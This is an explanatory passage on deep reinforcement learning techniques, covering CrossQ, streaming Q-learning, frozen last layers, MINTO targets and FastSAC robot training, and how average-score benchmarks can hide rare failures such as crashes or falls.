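CrossQ, a method for continuous actions such as steering angles, drops the target network but keeps the replay buffer. The first version of the paper, *CrossQ* (2019), reported that layer normalisation made training stable without a target network, but average scores were lower than with one. Bhatt and colleagues, who developed the method, therefore turned to batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread over a batch.

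Batch normalisation is difficult to use in Q-learning because the two batches involved have different statistics. The current states and actions come from the buffer, where they were collected by old policies, while the actions in the next states come from the current policy. Suppose a feature averages 2 in the first batch and 4 in the second. Normalising the batches separately makes both averages zero, so a state where the feature is 3 looks above average in the first batch and below average in the second. *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025), a study of tracing nerve fibres in brain scans, explains that CrossQ joins the two batches and passes them through the same network together, so that both use the same average, which is 3 in this example.

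Later results were mixed. Gallici and colleagues point out that the original evidence for CrossQ came from only six simulated control tasks, and adding its techniques to PQN lowered PQN's Atari scores. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) reports that Palenicek and colleagues found that CrossQ becomes unstable when it makes many updates per step, and that normalising the weights helps. Vincent and colleagues note that the group's improved version of CrossQ worked better with a target network.

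CrossQ keeps rare transitions for as long as any other method with the same buffer, but its batch normalisation makes the network's response to a rare event depend on the rest of the batch. Suppose a feature is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. In a batch of 256 with one collision, the feature's normalised value in the collision is about 16. With two collisions, it is about 11. CrossQ reduces this effect by also using running averages from earlier batches. Layer normalisation avoids it because it normalises each input separately.

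### Learning from each transition once

A streaming learner updates its network after every step, then discards the transition. It uses no buffer, batches or parallel simulators, which suits small devices that learn while they operate. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood tested this setting in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024). The deep Q-network and two other standard algorithms failed when their buffers held a single transition. They also did poorly with small and moderate buffers, and learned stably only with large ones.

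Their own methods learned without a buffer. The version for Q-learning, Stream Q(λ), combines layer normalisation with rescaled observations and rewards, initial weights that are mostly zero, and a step size that adapts during training. It also keeps a fading trace of each recent state and action. When a prediction error occurs, it corrects their value estimates in proportion to their traces. A collision can therefore lower the values of the steps that led to it, even though no transitions are stored.

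The learner gets only that one correction from the collision, and in the first driving example 24 uneventful passes were enough to outweigh one such correction. The trace fades within a number of steps and does not store the collision for later updates.

Streaming agents also learn less from the same amount of experience. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) had the network also predict its own future features, so that it would learn more from each observation. This made training unstable at first because consecutive observations are so similar, and the researchers changed the gradient updates to correct it. The resulting method beat earlier streaming methods on three sets of games and could train on a few ordinary processor cores. Better features might help a network recognise a danger that resembles an earlier one, but the researchers aimed at efficiency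 and did not address whether agents forget past accidents.

### Freezing only the last layer

Vincent and colleagues looked for a compromise between a full target network and none. They kept a delayed copy of only the last layer, which holds a small fraction of the weights, and used the online network's other layers for both predictions and targets.

In the earlier driving example, one correction moved the target from 8.2 to 8.38 without a target network, while a target network kept it at 8.2. If only the last layer is frozen, the features still change, so the target might rise to 8.29. Vincent and colleagues measured how much each update moves the targets and found that their method falls between using no target network and using a full one.

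In ordinary networks on Atari games, removing the target network reduced performance by 60% without the frozen layer and by 18% with it. An extended version of the method uses a chain of last layers. The first is frozen, and each later layer learns from targets computed with the one before it. With layer normalisation and a chain of ten, the agent scored 6% higher than one with a full target network. The chain lets value spread back several steps without waiting for the next copy, although the algorithm still has to draw each transition along the path.

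The method also worked on fixed data. Without a target network, conservative Q-learning scored 26% lower on ten Atari games, and the chain reduced the gap to 6%. Stream Q(λ), which has no target network, also learned more than 10% faster with a short chain.

The memory saving applies only to the networks. In a simulated control task, a frozen last layer cut the total number of weights by 49%, but Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the replay buffer may take up much more memory than the networks. Their method keeps that buffer, so it preserves rare events no better or worse than the original algorithm.

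### Using the lower of two estimates

Hendawy, Metternich and colleagues (2025), in *Use the Online Network If You Can*, kept the full target network but used it selectively. Their method, MINTO, computes the target as

y = r + γ max [ min( Q(s′, a′; w⁻), Q(s′, a′; w) ) ]

For each next action, MINTO takes the lower of the target and online networks' estimates, then picks the highest of these values across actions. If the target network values an action at 8.0, MINTO uses 8.0 when the online network's estimate is 8.4, but 7.6 when that estimate is 7.6. It therefore uses the online network's more recent estimate only when this lowers the value, which counteracts overestimation.

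On 15 Atari games, MINTO raised the deep Q-network's average score over training by 18%, and by 24% with a larger network and layer normalisation. Using only the online network's estimate did poorly, and using the higher of the online and target networks' estimates did worst. Averaging the two estimates or choosing between them at random did about as well as an ordinary target network, so the benefit came from taking the minimum, not just from using the online network's newer estimates. In continuous control, MINTO helped on two sets of tasks but not on a third. The convergence proof covers only the tabular case, and Hendawy and colleagues warn that taking the minimum may make estimates too low or interfere with exploration.

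The minimum could help with rare accidents, though Hendawy and colleagues did not test this. Suppose a vehicle is sliding on ice towards an obstacle and no action can prevent a crash. After training on such a crash, the online network's estimate for every action is −20, while the target network's is still 7. An ordinary target uses 7 until the next copy, but MINTO uses −20 immediately. If uneventful data later raise the online estimates above the target network's, MINTO keeps using the target network's lower values until the next copy. Decreases in estimated value therefore affect the targets sooner than increases do, by at most one update period.

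*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead prioritizes updates where the online and target networks agree. This could delay further learning from a rare accident, because just after the online network learns from it, the two networks are likely to disagree about the states involved.

The same paper describes target networks as still standard in value-based reinforcement learning. Recent applications continue to use them. *IRIS* (2026), for example, trains a deep Q-network to decide when ground devices should transmit to satellites, using both a replay buffer and a periodically copied target network.

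### Robot learning still uses both

Engineers usually train walking robots in thousands of parallel simulations with PPO, which uses neither a replay buffer nor a target network. *FastTD3* (2025) showed that an off-policy method could also learn quickly in this setting. The method combines TD3 with parallel simulation, large batches and a network that predicts a distribution of returns.

The same group extended this work to a second algorithm, FastSAC. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for humanoid robots in 15 minutes on one graphics card, then ran them on real robots. FastSAC has a replay buffer and two target networks, which move gradually towards the online networks. It uses layer normalisation in addition to the target networks, not as a replacement for them, and Seo and colleagues found that this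 helped stability in complex tasks.

Seo and colleagues value the buffer because simulating a humanoid on rough ground is slow, so extra updates on stored data usually shorten training. That reason did not apply to the games PQN was tested on, where the simulators were fast and reading from the buffer was the slow part. Whether a buffer saves time therefore depends on whether simulating or reading from the buffer takes longer.

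Even with a buffer, massively parallel training keeps each transition only briefly. Seo and colleagues ran 16,384 simulations at once for some tasks. A buffer of a million transitions, as in the Atari experiments, would hold only the latest 61 steps from each. Examples of a particular kind of fall would disappear from such a buffer almost immediately unless simulated robots kept falling in similar ways.

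Seo and colleagues make disturbances common in training instead of relying on a replay buffer to retain rare ones. They vary friction, mass and terrain at random and push the robots every few seconds. In the hardest version, they push the robots every one to three seconds, or about ten times in a 20-second episode. The training data therefore include many pushes, but no disturbances that the simulator lacks, such as a foot caught in a cable.

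Their choice of discount factor also affects how much a later fall matters. For simple walking, they found 0.97 better than higher values. At 0.97, a penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 5% of its size, compared with 37% at 0.99. A low discount factor can speed up learning, but it puts little penalty on actions that lead to a fall much later.

### What the average scores leave out

Gallici, Vincent, Hendawy, Seo and their colleagues judge their agents mainly by scores, rewards or win rates. None of the four studies tests safety or reports how often a frozen policy fails in rare situations.

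Some of their measures would hide such failures. Vincent and colleagues and Hendawy and colleagues both use the interquartile mean over five runs on each of 15 Atari games. This ignores the 18 lowest-scoring of the 75 runs, so the result would be the same if they had all scored zero. Both groups also average scores over the whole of training, so runs that learn quickly score higher. A run that scores 100 for the first nine-tenths of training and zero for the rest averages 90, while one that climbs steadily from zero to 100 averages 50 but ends with a far better policy.

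Seo and colleagues plot how well the robots follow commands for speed and movement, on average. If a robot fell once in 10,000 episodes, or about 56 hours, and lost all the reward for that episode, the average would drop by only 0.01%. Their real robot completed a dance of more than two minutes, which shows that the policy works outside the simulator but is little evidence of how often it would fall.

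Parallel simulators would let engineers count such failures quickly. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing a rate below one fall per 100 hours takes 300 hours without a fall. Running at real-time speed, 16,384 simulated robots would complete those hours in 66 seconds, and three million hours in about eight days. Engineers could run the same count on policies trained with and without a buffer or a target network. The count would measure the failure rate directly, which the average scores cannot do, but the result would hold only for the disturbances in the simulator.
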